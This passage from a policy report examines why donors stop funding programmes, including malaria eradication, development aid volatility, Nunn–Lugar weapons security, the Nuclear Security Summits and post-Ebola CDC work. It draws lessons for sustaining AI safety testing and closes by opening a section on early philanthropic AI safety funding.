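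These figures show what observers blamed, which may differ from what happened. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes (16%) were supported by detailed analysis. Weakened control accounted for 27 of those 45, so the main finding holds among the better-supported causes, though on much less evidence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that writers may have favoured causes they happened to study, and that staff of a national programme may have been slow to blame it. The "shortage of money" category includes both donors that left and governments too poor to pay.

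The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because a review of places where malaria returned cannot show how often malaria stayed away after a programme lost its funding. Cohen and colleagues cite a list of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, only four of which later had a resurgence. *A sticky situation* likewise argues that elimination has been unexpectedly stable. Losing funding may therefore be most dangerous when a country has suppressed malaria but not eliminated it.

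Donors left individual countries for different reasons. American aid supplied DDT to India for a fixed period, during which cases fell to about 100,000 a year. When the aid ended, India was more than 30% short of the insecticide it needed in 1965–66, and cases reached 6 million by 1976. In Thailand, donors phased out their support in 1970 after the share of blood tests positive for malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years it was 8%. In Zanzibar, the American aid agency thought a project had failed and ended it in the 1980s with about $1 million unspent. In Ethiopia, donors stopped paying in 1974 after a military coup. None of these is a clear case of donor fatigue, although all four left a country with less money for malaria control it still needed.

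Thailand illustrates what Cohen and colleagues call the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. The better a programme works, the fewer patients anyone sees, and the harder it is to justify the cost. They recommend treating malaria control like childhood vaccination, which governments fund every year even when the diseases are rare. The problem could be worse for AI safety. When malaria control stopped, patients began turning up at clinics within a few years, but if a donor stopped paying for tests of AI models, the resulting drop in reports of dangerous behaviour might look like an improvement.

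### Would steadier money have been enough?

If insecticide resistance was the main problem, the programme needed larger as well as steadier funding. Countries could switch to other insecticides, but these cost more than DDT. Nicaragua's campaign failed in 1960 when it faced both resistance and a shortage of funds. In India, by contrast, DDT still partly worked and alternatives were effective, so a reliable supply of insecticide would probably have prevented many cases.

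Complacency is harder to fix with money. Cohen and colleagues found 32 resurgences in which programmes weakened for reasons such as complacency or poor management. Mauritius, for example, stopped regular testing and cut back mosquito control after WHO certified it malaria-free. Extra funds would have helped there only if someone had checked that the work continued. The same is true of Sri Lanka, which had a surveillance system that did not respond.

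Health systems were weak partly because of how the programme spent its money. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign against smallpox, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that national malaria services worked separately from basic health services and usually paid better, so they attracted some of the best staff. When spraying ended, the weakened health services had to take over surveillance. More years of the same spending might have weakened them further. Fred Soper, a leading advocate of eradication, drew the opposite conclusion because he thought there was too little money to build health services and eradicate malaria at the same time, and that ordinary clinics would never make the necessary house visits. Many of the countries that WHO certified as malaria-free had long-established control programmes and rural health services before they eliminated the disease, which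 supports his critics.

The strongest reason to doubt that money would have saved the programme is that nobody knew how to eradicate malaria in tropical Africa, as critics said in 1955. By 1969, only about 4 million of the 220 million Africans in originally malarious areas lived where the disease had gone. Steadier funding could have paid for decades of control there, but donors had agreed to fund a time-limited campaign. Baird (2019) adds in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* that the all-or-nothing goal made great progress look like defeat. Global deaths from malaria had fallen by an estimated 80%, but WHO had no plan for keeping that gain if eradication failed.

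## Why aid donors stop paying: the evidence since the 1990s

OECD figures show that official development assistance (ODA) from rich countries fell from about 0.33% of their combined national income in 1992 to about 0.22% in 1997. In real terms it fell by 21%, then the largest drop since the OECD set up its committee of donors in 1961, according to *Official development assistance rises, although few countries meet UN target*, a summary of the OECD's 1999 report. Aid fell more as a share of income because donors' economies kept growing. Donors made a larger real-terms cut in 2025 alone (OECD, 2026).

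Many people in the field called the fall in aid during the 1990s "aid fatigue", but some donors showed no sign of it. In the middle of the decade, Randel and German reviewed donors' prospects country by country. They expected Japan, then the largest donor, to cut its aid by 14% in 1996, its first cut in nine years. They attributed this partly to the poor state of Japan's public finances. But Luxembourg was raising its aid on a fixed timetable towards the UN target of 0.7% of national income, and they had no doubt it would get there.

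Aid rose by 9.6% in real terms in 1998, partly because of short-term help during the Asian financial crisis, and was back to about 0.33% of national income by 2005. The recovery was weaker than it looks. *Measuring the Cost of Aid Volatility* (Kharas, 2008) shows that Iraq and Nigeria's combined share of the world's aid rose by almost 25 percentage points between 2000 and 2006. Much of this increase was debt cancellation, which the OECD counts as aid although the recipient gets no new money.

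### The end of the Cold War

Boschini and Olofsgård (2007), in *Foreign aid*, tested whether donors gave more aid when the communist threat looked greater. They studied 17 donors between 1970 and 1997, using military spending in the Eastern bloc as a measure of the threat. They found that aid rose and fell with that spending during the Cold War but not in the 1990s, and concluded that donors cut aid because they had lost an important reason for giving it, which was to compete with communism.

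The study has only a few years of data from after the Cold War, so it is hard to tell whether a relationship has ended or is just difficult to detect. A 2005 draft by Boschini and Olofsgård also suggested that donors had become less strategic about which countries they helped, but the published version found no robust effect of this kind. Events after 2001 fit their main argument better. Afghanistan and Iraq both received a much larger share of the world's aid once American troops were fighting there, though debt relief inflates the figure for Iraq.

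On this account, donors gave aid to buy support against a rival as well as to help the poor. When the rival disappeared, they could stop paying without having grown tired of helping the poor.

### Banking crises

Several donors also had banking crises in the early 1990s. The Center for Global Development's *Does Aid Crash During Crises?* (2009) cites an earlier comparison of Finland, Japan, Norway and Sweden, whose aid fell by 10% to 62%, with larger cuts after larger crises. Its author admitted that the comparison was crude, because countries without a banking crisis were also cutting aid after the Cold War.

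*International aid and financial crises in donor countries* (Dang, Knack and Rogers, 2013) uses data on 24 donors from 1977 to 2010. It estimates that a banking crisis leaves a donor's aid at least 28% below what it would otherwise have been, and that aid reaches its lowest point about a decade after the crisis. An earlier version with data to 2007, discussed in *Will this time be different?* (Green, 2010), estimated a fall of 20–25%.

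These percentages compare aid with what it would have been without a crisis, so the drop from its starting level may be much smaller. If a donor's aid would have grown from $1 billion to $1.3 billion but ends up 28% below that, the donor gives $936 million, only about 6% less than at the start.

Aid falls after a banking crisis partly because governments spend heavily on rescuing banks and then have to service the debt. The loss of national income reduces aid further. Dang and colleagues found that when a donor's income per head falls by 1%, its aid per head falls by about 3%.

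Mascarenhas (2025), in *The Impacts of Donor Financial Crises*, repeated the analysis and found a similar fall in the period to 2010. When she added data up to 2018, ten years after the 2007–2008 crisis, the fall in total aid was no longer statistically significant, and aid given directly to other countries did not fall significantly either. Aid through multilateral bodies, such as UN agencies and development banks, did fall. In her main estimate, it reached its lowest point about 17 years after the start of a crisis, when it was 10.7% lower. She also found that donors tied more of their direct aid, requiring recipients to spend it on goods and services from the donor country. Earlier research she cites found that tying aid raises recipients' costs by 15–30%.

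Her results suggest that donors under pressure protect the money they control themselves, which should worry anyone planning an international body for AI safety. The date of the lowest point is less certain, because she modelled aid after a crisis as a smooth curve, and the date depends partly on the curve's shape. She also had few countries for comparison, since only three of her 24 donors avoided a banking crisis altogether.

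Governments also have some choice about whether to cut aid in a financial crisis. After the 2008 crisis, Ireland cut its planned aid budget for 2009 by 24%, and Iceland ruled out new commitments for the foreseeable future. *Foreign Aid in Hard Times* (2011) reports that the United States and Britain, whose banks were at the centre of the crisis, promised to maintain or increase their aid.

A banking crisis strains a donor's budget, but if aid takes a decade or more to recover, people who depend on it will find it hard to tell whether the donor is short of money or has lost interest. The shortage may also lead to a loss of interest, since officials who have worked with a smaller aid budget for ten years may come to treat it as normal.

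### Voters, corruption and the news

Surveys do not show that voters have tired of aid. Mascarenhas cites research in which more than 70% of people in donor countries consistently supported aid, including in years when their governments were cutting it. In a European Union survey in December 2020, 91% thought it important for the EU to fund humanitarian work abroad, up from 79% in 2010, when much of Europe was recovering from the banking crisis. However, people can approve of aid in a survey without giving anything up, and may still put it last when a government has to choose between aid and hospitals.

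Corruption is a common complaint about aid. *Does Corruption Cause Aid Fatigue?* (Bauhr, Charron and Nasiritousi, 2013) analysed a 2009 survey covering the 27 countries then in the EU. People who thought corruption was common in developing countries were less likely to support aid, although the strength of this link depended on their country and on how they understood the problem. Some people see corruption as a reason to help, because the most corrupt countries are often the neediest. A survey from a single year cannot show whether worries about corruption led governments to cut aid in the 1990s.

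*Turning a Blind Eye?* reports experiments in which people read about different cases of corruption in aid. Their reactions depended on how much money was involved, whether the aid still achieved its purpose and how normal such corruption seemed in the country. Corruption turned them against the project or organisation involved, but did not make them want to cut aid in general.

News coverage can also influence which emergencies receive money. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied how the American government responded to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or another big news story, although these events did not change how much help people needed. This is strong evidence that media attention affects emergency relief. It is weaker evidence about long-term aid,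 which governments plan years ahead, and it does not show that anyone had grown tired of giving.

### Is fatigue a cause?

In the 1990s, donors had lost a strategic motive for giving aid and several of them were short of money, which is enough to explain the fall in aid without fatigue. But neither of the main studies measured how willing officials were to give, so they cannot rule fatigue out. One could also argue that fatigue determined which budgets governments cut once money was tight.

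Donors' total aid budgets seem to have a good deal of inertia. In Mascarenhas's estimates for 1977–2018, a donor's aid in one year was a good predictor of its aid in the next, even after she accounted for its income and population. This is evidence against the strongest version of the fatigue theory, which predicts that donors become more likely to stop the longer they have paid. But a donor that tires of one country or organisation can move the money to another without cutting its total.

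Fatigue is therefore a more plausible explanation when donors lose interest in a particular project than when aid falls generally. The experiments on corruption support this. An international AI testing body would resemble a single project because it would have one purpose and few donors, so it could lose support after a scandal or a series of dull reports, even in years when governments were generous overall.

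### What unreliable aid costs

Donors' changes of mind hurt the governments that depend on them. In *Aid Volatility*, Bulíř and Hamann (2003) compared aid with the revenue that recipient governments raised at home. They removed the long-term trend from both and divided the variance of aid by the variance of revenue. If this ratio, which they called Φ, is above 1, aid is less steady than revenue. They repeated the exercise with more countries and years in *Volatility of Development Aid* (2007). The table gives their results with aid and revenue as percentages of GDP.

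| Value of Φ | 72 countries, 1975–1997 | 76 countries, 1975–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all countries | 3.94 | 14.2 |
| Median, all countries | 1.10 | 6.2 |
| Average, countries where aid exceeds half of revenue | 7.42 | 4.8 |

The averages exaggerate the problem because a few countries with very erratic aid pull them up. In the first study, aid to the median country was only slightly more volatile than its revenue. When Bulíř and Hamann measured both in dollars per person, the median ratio fell to 0.36, so aid was steadier than revenue. In the second study, the median was above 1 on both measures. Since Φ compares variances, a value of 6.2 means typical swings in aid were about two and a half times as large as those in revenue.

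The studies seem to disagree about which countries had the most erratic aid. In the first, aid was most erratic, relative to revenue, in the countries that depended on it most, but in the second it was least erratic there. The main reason is probably that the second study used logarithms, which measure proportional changes. If aid to a fairly rich country doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP, the logarithm changes a lot, even though the finance ministry would barely notice the extra money. The first study used the original values, so it gave more weight to swings in large amounts of aid. Bulíř and Hamann themselves consider this the right approach for judging the effect on a government's budget.

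Donors' promises did not reliably predict how much aid would arrive. Between 2000 and 2003, official lenders promised about 40% more in long-term loans than they paid out, and poorer countries received about half of what lenders had promised them. An earlier study of 48 developing countries, which Bulíř and Hamann cite, found that governments most often responded to a shortfall in aid by cutting spending, and less often by raising taxes.

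Kharas tried to put a price on this uncertainty. He treated aid as if it were the income from an investment, and asked how much less a government would accept in return for a guaranteed payment. The difference is the loss from volatility:

Loss = E(A) × Sσ ÷ (1 + r + Sσ)

Here E(A) is the aid a country expects, σ is the typical size of swings in aid relative to that amount, and r is the interest rate on a safe investment after inflation. S is the price of risk, meaning the extra return investors demand for each unit of volatility. Kharas uses 0.388, the figure for the American stock market between 1970 and 2006. If a country expects $100 million a year, σ is 0.5 and r is 2%, the loss is about $16 million, so the uncertain $100 million is worth the same to the country as a guaranteed $84 million.

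Kharas put the loss for all recipients together at 15–20% of the value of aid, or about $16 billion a year. This is an estimate of the burden of risk, not a sum that went missing. It assumes that a finance minister dislikes risk about as much as an investor in New York does, which may understate risk aversion in a poor country that cannot easily borrow. Kharas defends the comparison by pointing to the size of the worst shocks. He found 72 cases between 1970 and 2006 in which aid fell over two years by an amount equal to at least 15% of a country's income per head. These made up 1.7% of the periods he examined. Falls in income of this size were about as rare in rich countries in the twentieth century, and wars and the Great Depression caused most of them.

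Kharas's estimate also counts some changes in aid that helped the recipient or reflected its success. Aid rises after an earthquake because people need it, and it fell sharply in Chile, Malaysia and Turkey as those countries became rich enough to do without it. Kharas adjusted for some of these changes by checking whether aid moved against a country's economic cycle, but his headline figure includes them.

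Unreliable aid can also change which projects governments choose. Kharas cites research showing that investors prefer quick projects, even ones that do less for growth, when losing funding partway could make a long project worthless. Training specialists takes years, so it is the kind of spending that unreliable aid discourages.

Having more donors can steady a recipient's total income, but only if they do not all cut at the same time. If each donor's budget varies for its own reasons, the changes partly cancel out. In 2025 the five largest donors all reduced their aid, which the OECD says had never happened before.

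### When outside money ends

Donors often ask whether a project will be "sustainable", meaning that it will continue without them. Kremer and Miguel (2004), in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, tested several ways of achieving this in a programme that treated schoolchildren in Kenya for intestinal worms. The drugs are cheap and work well, but children get reinfected, so they need treatment twice a year indefinitely. The project covered 75 primary schools with more than 30,000 pupils, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials. The researchers randomly divided the schools into three groups, which began treatment at different times.

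Some schools then asked parents to pay a small part of the cost, and the share of children who took the drugs was 80% lower than in schools where treatment was free. Lessons on how to avoid worms did not change children's behaviour, and an attempt to mobilise people using a technique from psychology also failed.

Deworming is partly a public good because a treated child passes on fewer worms to others, which may help explain why so few parents paid. The journal version of *The Illusion of Sustainability* found that people were also less likely to take the drugs if their friends, or their friends' friends, had been in contact with the programme. Kremer and Miguel concluded that outside subsidies would remain necessary, at least in the short run.

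The trial shows what happens when users have to pay, not when a government takes over from a donor. It also covered one treatment in one district. Its main lesson is that a programme can be excellent value and still collapse if a donor expects its users to finance it.

The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, ended its HIV support in Romania in 2010, after the country had become too rich to qualify. The government was the obvious replacement, but programmes that gave clean needles to people who injected drugs shrank. New HIV diagnoses in this group rose from fewer than ten a year to more than 100 in 2011. The loss of funding was probably not the only cause. At about the same time, many users switched from heroin to synthetic stimulants, which people inject more often, so they needed more clean needles when fewer were available.

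Romania's average income showed that its government could afford needles, but the government did not necessarily want to buy them, since few politicians win votes by helping people who inject drugs. Similarly, a government with enough money for AI testers could choose not to hire them if it expected unwelcome findings.

India's Avahan programme survived a similar change. The Gates Foundation started it in 2003 to prevent HIV among sex workers and other people at high risk in six states. From 2009 the foundation handed the work to the Indian government in stages, beginning with a small share of the local projects. Services largely continued, although some payments arrived late and local organisations lost some of their freedom to adapt the work.

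Avahan's handover had several advantages. The Indian government already ran an HIV programme with a similar approach, so officials did not need persuading that the work was worthwhile. Before the handover, the foundation brought salaries and other costs closer to what the government normally paid. Handing over a few projects first also gave both sides time to correct mistakes. However, India's own programme still used some foreign money, so the country did not have to pay for everything when the foundation left.

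### The case for leaving

Donors sometimes have good reasons to stop. If a donor pays for a service year after year, the recipient government can spend its own money on something else, and may never build the staff and budget to run the service itself. Officials may also answer to the donor more than to the people they serve. A government might govern better with fewer donors. Kharas describes donors who support one part of the economy for a year, then move to another, and who duplicate one another's research because they do not know what the others are doing.

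This argument is more convincing for a planned exit than for a sudden one. The study of 48 countries found that when aid falls short, governments tend to cut spending before they raise taxes. A sudden exit therefore often ends the service without making the government more independent. With several years' notice, a government can at least train staff and budget for the cost before the money stops.

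Some critics believe aid encourages corruption, in which case withdrawing it could do some good in itself. The evidence is inconclusive. Hellmann lists two studies that link aid to less corruption, one that links it to more, and one that finds no significant effect. Most earlier research relied on people's impressions of corruption in a whole country, which are a poor guide to what happened to the aid.

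The best argument for a donor leaving a project is that someone else may need the money more. A donor that kept funding malaria control or schools in Chile or Malaysia as those countries grew richer would have had less for poorer ones. Because charities and governments have limited budgets, a donor that never leaves a project cannot start many new ones.

By the same reasoning, a donor should sometimes keep paying for a very long time. If deworming costs little and helps many children, funding it every year may be a better use of money than funding an expensive project that will one day support itself. Before stopping, a donor needs to know whether someone else is able and willing to pay, and what will happen if nobody does. In Romania, donors could learn only part of this from average income.

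## Security programmes funded in a crisis, 1991–2020

Malaria control became harder to justify as cases fell. Three later US-led efforts faced this difficulty from the start because their purpose was to prevent disasters. The first aimed to secure Soviet weapons after 1991, the second to keep bomb material from terrorists between 2010 and 2016, and the third to detect epidemics abroad after the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

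### The Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had more than 11,000 nuclear warheads on missiles and bombers in what became Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar feared that someone would steal or sell some of them. In November 1991 Congress passed their amendment, which let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget on guarding and destroying Soviet weapons.

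The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes the programme's results. Promises of American aid helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. Belarus was the last of the three to become free of them, in November 1996, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. By January 2014 the programme had helped take 7,616 warheads, 2,531 missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines out of service. It also paid for most of a plant at Shchuch'ye in Russia that destroyed about 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent.

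American agencies also improved security at sites that stored warheads, plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department began with quick measures such as stronger doors, locks and fences, then added sensors, central alarms and electronic entry controls. Until then, a thief might have met little resistance. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told PRI (2015), an American radio network, that Russian security was "dramatically better" than in the 1990s. Bomb material not in use now sat in a steel vault with guards and cameras, and detectors at the door would catch an employee carrying it out.

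The Defense Department's programme received about $300–400 million a year in its first decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001). Related work then spread to other departments and regions. Total American spending on all this work reached about $1.65 billion in the 2013 budget year, then fell to $1.25 billion in 2015.

In 2002 the G8, seven rich democracies and Russia, promised $20 billion over ten years for a Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. The American half was not really new money, since the United States was already spending about $1 billion a year. But the State Department later counted $21 billion in contributions, so the donors seem to have kept their promise.

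### The science centre

Another worry was that weapons scientists, many of whom had lost their jobs or gone months without pay, might sell their knowledge. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which gave these scientists grants for civilian research. Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, recalls that the Russian parliament was not prepared to ratify the agreement, so the centre operated on a temporary basis for 18 years.

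By 2001 the centre had a budget of more than $70 million a year. In all it awarded $836.5 million in grants, about $220 million of it from the United States. The Congressional Research Service says the money supported more than 70,000 former weapons scientists, but Schweitzer puts the number at more than 30,000, plus thousands of civilians whose skills could have been useful for weapons. The lower figure seems safer, because American government auditors found in 2007 that a similar Energy Department programme had inflated its total by including people who had never worked on weapons.

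Neither figure shows how many scientists would have sold their knowledge without a grant. Some of the money may have helped the institutes that donors wanted to shrink. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* reports that congressional investigators thought American money had helped Russian weapons institutes recruit younger scientists and keep staff who might have moved abroad.

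Contributions for projects at the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow began to decline in 2003. Western officials were becoming more concerned about Asia and the Middle East and wanted Russia to pay a larger share. By 2006 Russian officials were losing interest too, and some called the centre a "competitor". President Medvedev announced Russia's withdrawal in August 2010. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the centre's secretariat moved to Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

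Russian officials said the centre had done its job, which was partly true. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* notes that most Soviet-era weapons scientists had died or retired and that Russia was spending more on science. It adds that Russian security agencies disliked the centre's tax-free status and feared espionage. Schweitzer thinks the decisive problem was that nobody in the Russian government wanted to take responsibility for the centre. He had expected it to last ten years, and admits that he and others later urged it to continue because this was easier than rethinking its purpose.

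### Why Russia ended the cooperation

The Nunn–Lugar work in Russia depended on an agreement due to expire in June 2013. The United States proposed an almost identical replacement, but in October 2012 Russia refused to sign it. *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* (Collina) quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry as wanting "a more modern legal framework".

One Russian objection was that the agreement was one-sided. American officials could visit Russian military sites to check how Russia used American equipment, but Russian officials had no similar access in the United States. TASS reported that an unnamed Russian diplomat had called the agreement discriminatory and complained that the Americans were learning too much about Russian weapons. The agreement also protected the American government and its contractors from almost all liability for accidents, and a dispute over this protection had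 nearly ended the agreement in 2006.

Status also mattered. Russia had signed the original agreement when it was nearly bankrupt, but by 2012 it could pay for much of the work itself. The analyst Brian Finlay, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called the programme "an enduring political embarrassment for Moscow". Some American experts thought Russia's request for more equal terms was reasonable. Lugar believed Russian officials wanted to amend the agreement rather than end it.

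A narrower agreement in 2013 kept some civilian nuclear work going but excluded Russia's Ministry of Defence. In December 2014 Russia also ended most cooperation at sites run by Rosatom, its state nuclear corporation. Arms Control Today's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports that this left joint security improvements unfinished at eight sites. Rosatom said it would resume cooperation only on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect". In October 2016 Russia suspended one agreement on research and terminated another on converting reactors to safer fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

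The American government still wanted the work to continue, but Congress was less committed. Dvorkin (2015), a Russian analyst, recalls that Republicans had wanted to curtail the programme in President George W. Bush's first term because Russia was spending heavily on modernising its nuclear weapons. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the House of Representatives tried to make further money conditional on Russian withdrawal from Ukraine. That December, Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security in Russia. However, a shortage of American money did not end the programme. Reif (2015), in *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia*, found that about $100 million in unspent money was still available if Russia agreed to cooperate.

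This was political resistance by the recipient country, not donor fatigue. The Energy Department said Russia would pay for the unfinished security work itself, so Russia's main objection was to foreign access rather than to the work or its cost. An AI laboratory could likewise spend generously on its own safety tests but refuse to let outsiders repeat them.

Russia's promise to pay did not guarantee that it would do the work well. Experts feared that guarding old material would have to compete with building new weapons. Bunn worried about theft by insiders and pointed to the 2012 arrest of the director and two deputy directors of one of Russia's largest factories for bomb material. After the Americans lost access, they had fewer ways to tell whether such problems were getting worse.

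### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010, and leaders met three more times before the series ended in 2016. Each government made its own promises rather than negotiating a treaty, such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium or tightening its regulations, and reported on its progress. Leaders risked embarrassment if they came to a summit with nothing to announce.

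A study summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that 53 states took more than 935 actions to strengthen nuclear security as a result of this method. The total does not show how much each action reduced the risk of theft, or how many states would have taken without the summits.

Some results were easier to verify. At the last Nuclear Security Summit, Argentina and Indonesia joined about a dozen countries that had removed all their highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to PBS's *Summit explores how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists*. Bunn (2016) reports in *The Nuclear Security Summit* that Japan and the United States also removed hundreds of kilograms of bomb material from Japan, and that China agreed to accept outside reviews of its nuclear security. Enough countries had ratified a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear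 material for it to come into force. But Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* judged that the summits had fallen short of Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable material.

The summits did not protect the American budget for this work. In 2014, a summit year, the administration proposed cutting it for the third year in a row (Roth 2014). Two of the main programmes together received $862 million in the 2014 budget year and $597 million in 2015, a fall of 31%, according to the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns for arms control. Most of the reduction, $224 million of the $265 million, came from the administration's own request rather than from Congress. Some of the work was finished and some had become impossible in Russia, but critics argued that the money should have gone to new threats elsewhere.

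An earlier summit had done more to raise spending. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up work on Russian warhead storage. American funding for security at Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces sites rose to $152.8 million in 2007, and the Energy Department finished the improvements nearly two years early. Governments may find it easier to fund a specific agreement between two presidents, covering sites that officials have already identified, than a general promise by dozens of leaders.

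In 2016 the leaders promised to "continuously strengthen" nuclear security and agreed plans for five international bodies to carry on the work, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security*. In *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*, Roth and Bunn examined what those bodies did over about the next four years. They found that the plans mostly endorsed existing activities and that none of the bodies had filled a substantial part of the summits' role.

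The IAEA was supposed to take the lead. At its ministerial conference in December 2016, ministers gave five-minute speeches without real discussion, and very few announced meaningful progress. Many IAEA members had not attended the summits, and some did not want the Agency to follow decisions in which they had no say. The Agency's nuclear security division spent €38 million in 2016–2017 but only €24 million in 2018–2019.

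Some nuclear security work did not decline. Twenty more countries accepted the treaty amendment after it came into force, bringing the total to 123, and the IAEA organised reviews of countries' nuclear security at about the same rate as before. These activities were supported by a treaty or a permanent staff, whereas countries needed another summit to keep announcing new promises regularly.

### Money after Ebola

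Congress approved a large emergency package in response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. About $1 billion of it went to helping other countries prevent and detect outbreaks, mostly through the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the government's aid agency, according to Government Executive (2018). This money supported the Global Health Security Agenda, an international initiative to strengthen countries' own laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency teams.

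When Ebola broke out in a remote forest in Congo in 2017, specialists whom the CDC had trained helped to contain it quickly. The CDC had also paid for an emergency operations centre in the capital, Kinshasa, but the Bangor Daily News' *CDC to cut global disease outbreak prevention by 80 percent* (2018) reported that the centre still needed trained staff and a reliable way to collect data from the rest of the country.

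The emergency package lasted only five years. In January 2018 the CDC told its staff that it expected the money to run out and planned to reduce or end its work in 39 of the 49 countries where it was supporting the initiative. KFF's *CDC To Cut Back Disease Prevention, Surveillance Operations In 39 Foreign Countries* carries a report that the package had included $582 million for this work. The Hill's *CDC to cut global disease prevention efforts by 80 percent* lists the ten countries on which the CDC would concentrate from October 2019. Liberia was among them, but Guinea and Sierra Leone, the other two countries at the centre of the 2014 epidemic, were not. Congo and China were also due to lose support.

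The "80 percent" in many headlines matches the share of countries affected, 39 of 49. The proposed funding cut was somewhat smaller, from about $180 million a year to about $60 million, according to WGBH's *Trump Proposes Deep Cuts in Detecting Disease Outbreaks Worldwide* (2018).

AVMA's *CDC to downsize international epidemic prevention work* states that the CDC planned to withdraw from 39 countries only if Congress provided no new money. KFF's *A Check Up on US Global Health Policy After One Year* found that global health programmes still had strong bipartisan support in Congress, and that about half the public wanted the United States to play a major or leading role. The plan shows how vulnerable the posts were, but not that the CDC had left those countries by 2020.

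COVID-19 emerged a few months after the emergency money was due to run out. The pandemic showed that the need for surveillance had not ended with Ebola, although the timing does not establish that the expiry caused the pandemic or that keeping every post would have stopped it.

In 2022 governments created the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to help poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers between emergencies. The fund is a permanent institution, but its income is not guaranteed because it relies on voluntary contributions.

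### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists often describe a cycle of panic and neglect. After a frightening event, politicians quickly approve a large sum, often as a one-off payment because this is easier than finding room in the regular budget. Agencies use the money to hire people and open laboratories, which cost money every year. If these prevent another disaster, there is little to report, and politicians turn to more visible problems. When the one-off money runs out, agencies cut the posts it paid for.

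The table compares this theory with spending on the programmes. Some American figures overlap because the first row includes most of the work in the next two rows.

| Programme | Earlier spending | Later spending | Does it fit the cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American work against nuclear, chemical and biological threats abroad | $1.65 billion, 2013 | $1.25 billion, 2015 | Partly: much of the work in Russia had finished or lost Russian consent |
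| Defense Department's biological programme | $72 million, 2007 | $257 million, 2015 | No |
| Two Energy Department nuclear security programmes | $862 million, 2014 | $597 million, 2015 | Partly: leaders were still holding summits |
| IAEA nuclear security division | €38 million, 2016–2017 | €24 million, 2018–2019 | Yes, though other causes are possible |
| CDC work on outbreaks abroad | About $180 million a year | About $60 million a year, proposed in 2018 | Yes, if Congress accepted the proposal |

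The Nunn–Lugar programme is the clearest evidence against a simple cycle in which funding falls once a crisis passes. The sense of immediate crisis had passed by 1993, but American spending on this kind of work continued for two decades and grew from its original $400 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012) puts it at more than $1 billion a year.

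One explanation is that the programme's supporters kept finding new reasons to fund it. They first warned of chaos in the Soviet Union, then of smuggling, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they presented the programme as protection against terrorism. Its money also came through the annual defence budget, so unlike the Ebola package it had no single expiry date. It also had committed supporters in Congress, including the two senators it was named after.

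The growth of the Defense Department's biological programme is harder to explain as a response to one emergency. Its budget more than doubled between 2007 and 2008, when the programme planned to expand laboratory security in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Georgia, and kept growing for most of the next six years. The Ebola epidemic added $60 million to the 2014 budget, but the increase had begun years earlier. Officials worried that terrorists might obtain dangerous pathogens, and a continuing fear like this can sometimes sustain spending without a recent disaster.

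Not every cut shows neglect. Funding for security at Strategic Rocket Forces sites fell from $152.8 million in 2007 to $34.4 million in 2009 because most of the construction was complete. The Energy Department then increased it again to pay for maintenance and training, which helped Russian staff take over equipment that would otherwise have deteriorated. By contrast, staff at the Kinshasa emergency centre were still learning their jobs when its American supporters began planning to leave.

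Invisible success plausibly contributes to the cycle, but it affects some kinds of prevention more than others. Lugar could show Congress a scorecard of destroyed missiles and deactivated warheads. It is much harder to show that a better laboratory in Kenya or a working relationship with its director has prevented an attack. In a 2012 review cited by the Congressional Research Service, the National Academy of Sciences described measuring such results as "complex and challenging". That year's defence law barred the biological programme from committing more than 80% of its money until the Secretary of Defense had certified its effectiveness, although its overall budget continued to rise.

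The strongest evidence for the cycle concerns temporary money rather than public attention. In early 2018, according to KFF's *CDC Set To Cease 80% Of Global Epidemic Prevention Activities*, President Trump and senior officials were still saying that controlling outbreaks was important, but experts did not expect them to replace the Ebola package. The posts it funded would disappear unless someone found new money, so nobody had to argue that they were useless. If a government hired AI testers with emergency funds after an accident, their posts would also depend on new money once those funds ran out.

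## AI safety's dependence on a few philanthropists, 2014–2026

Private donors paid for AI safety research for years before any government set up an institute to test frontier models. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the previous year. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed about $1.2 million of that money.

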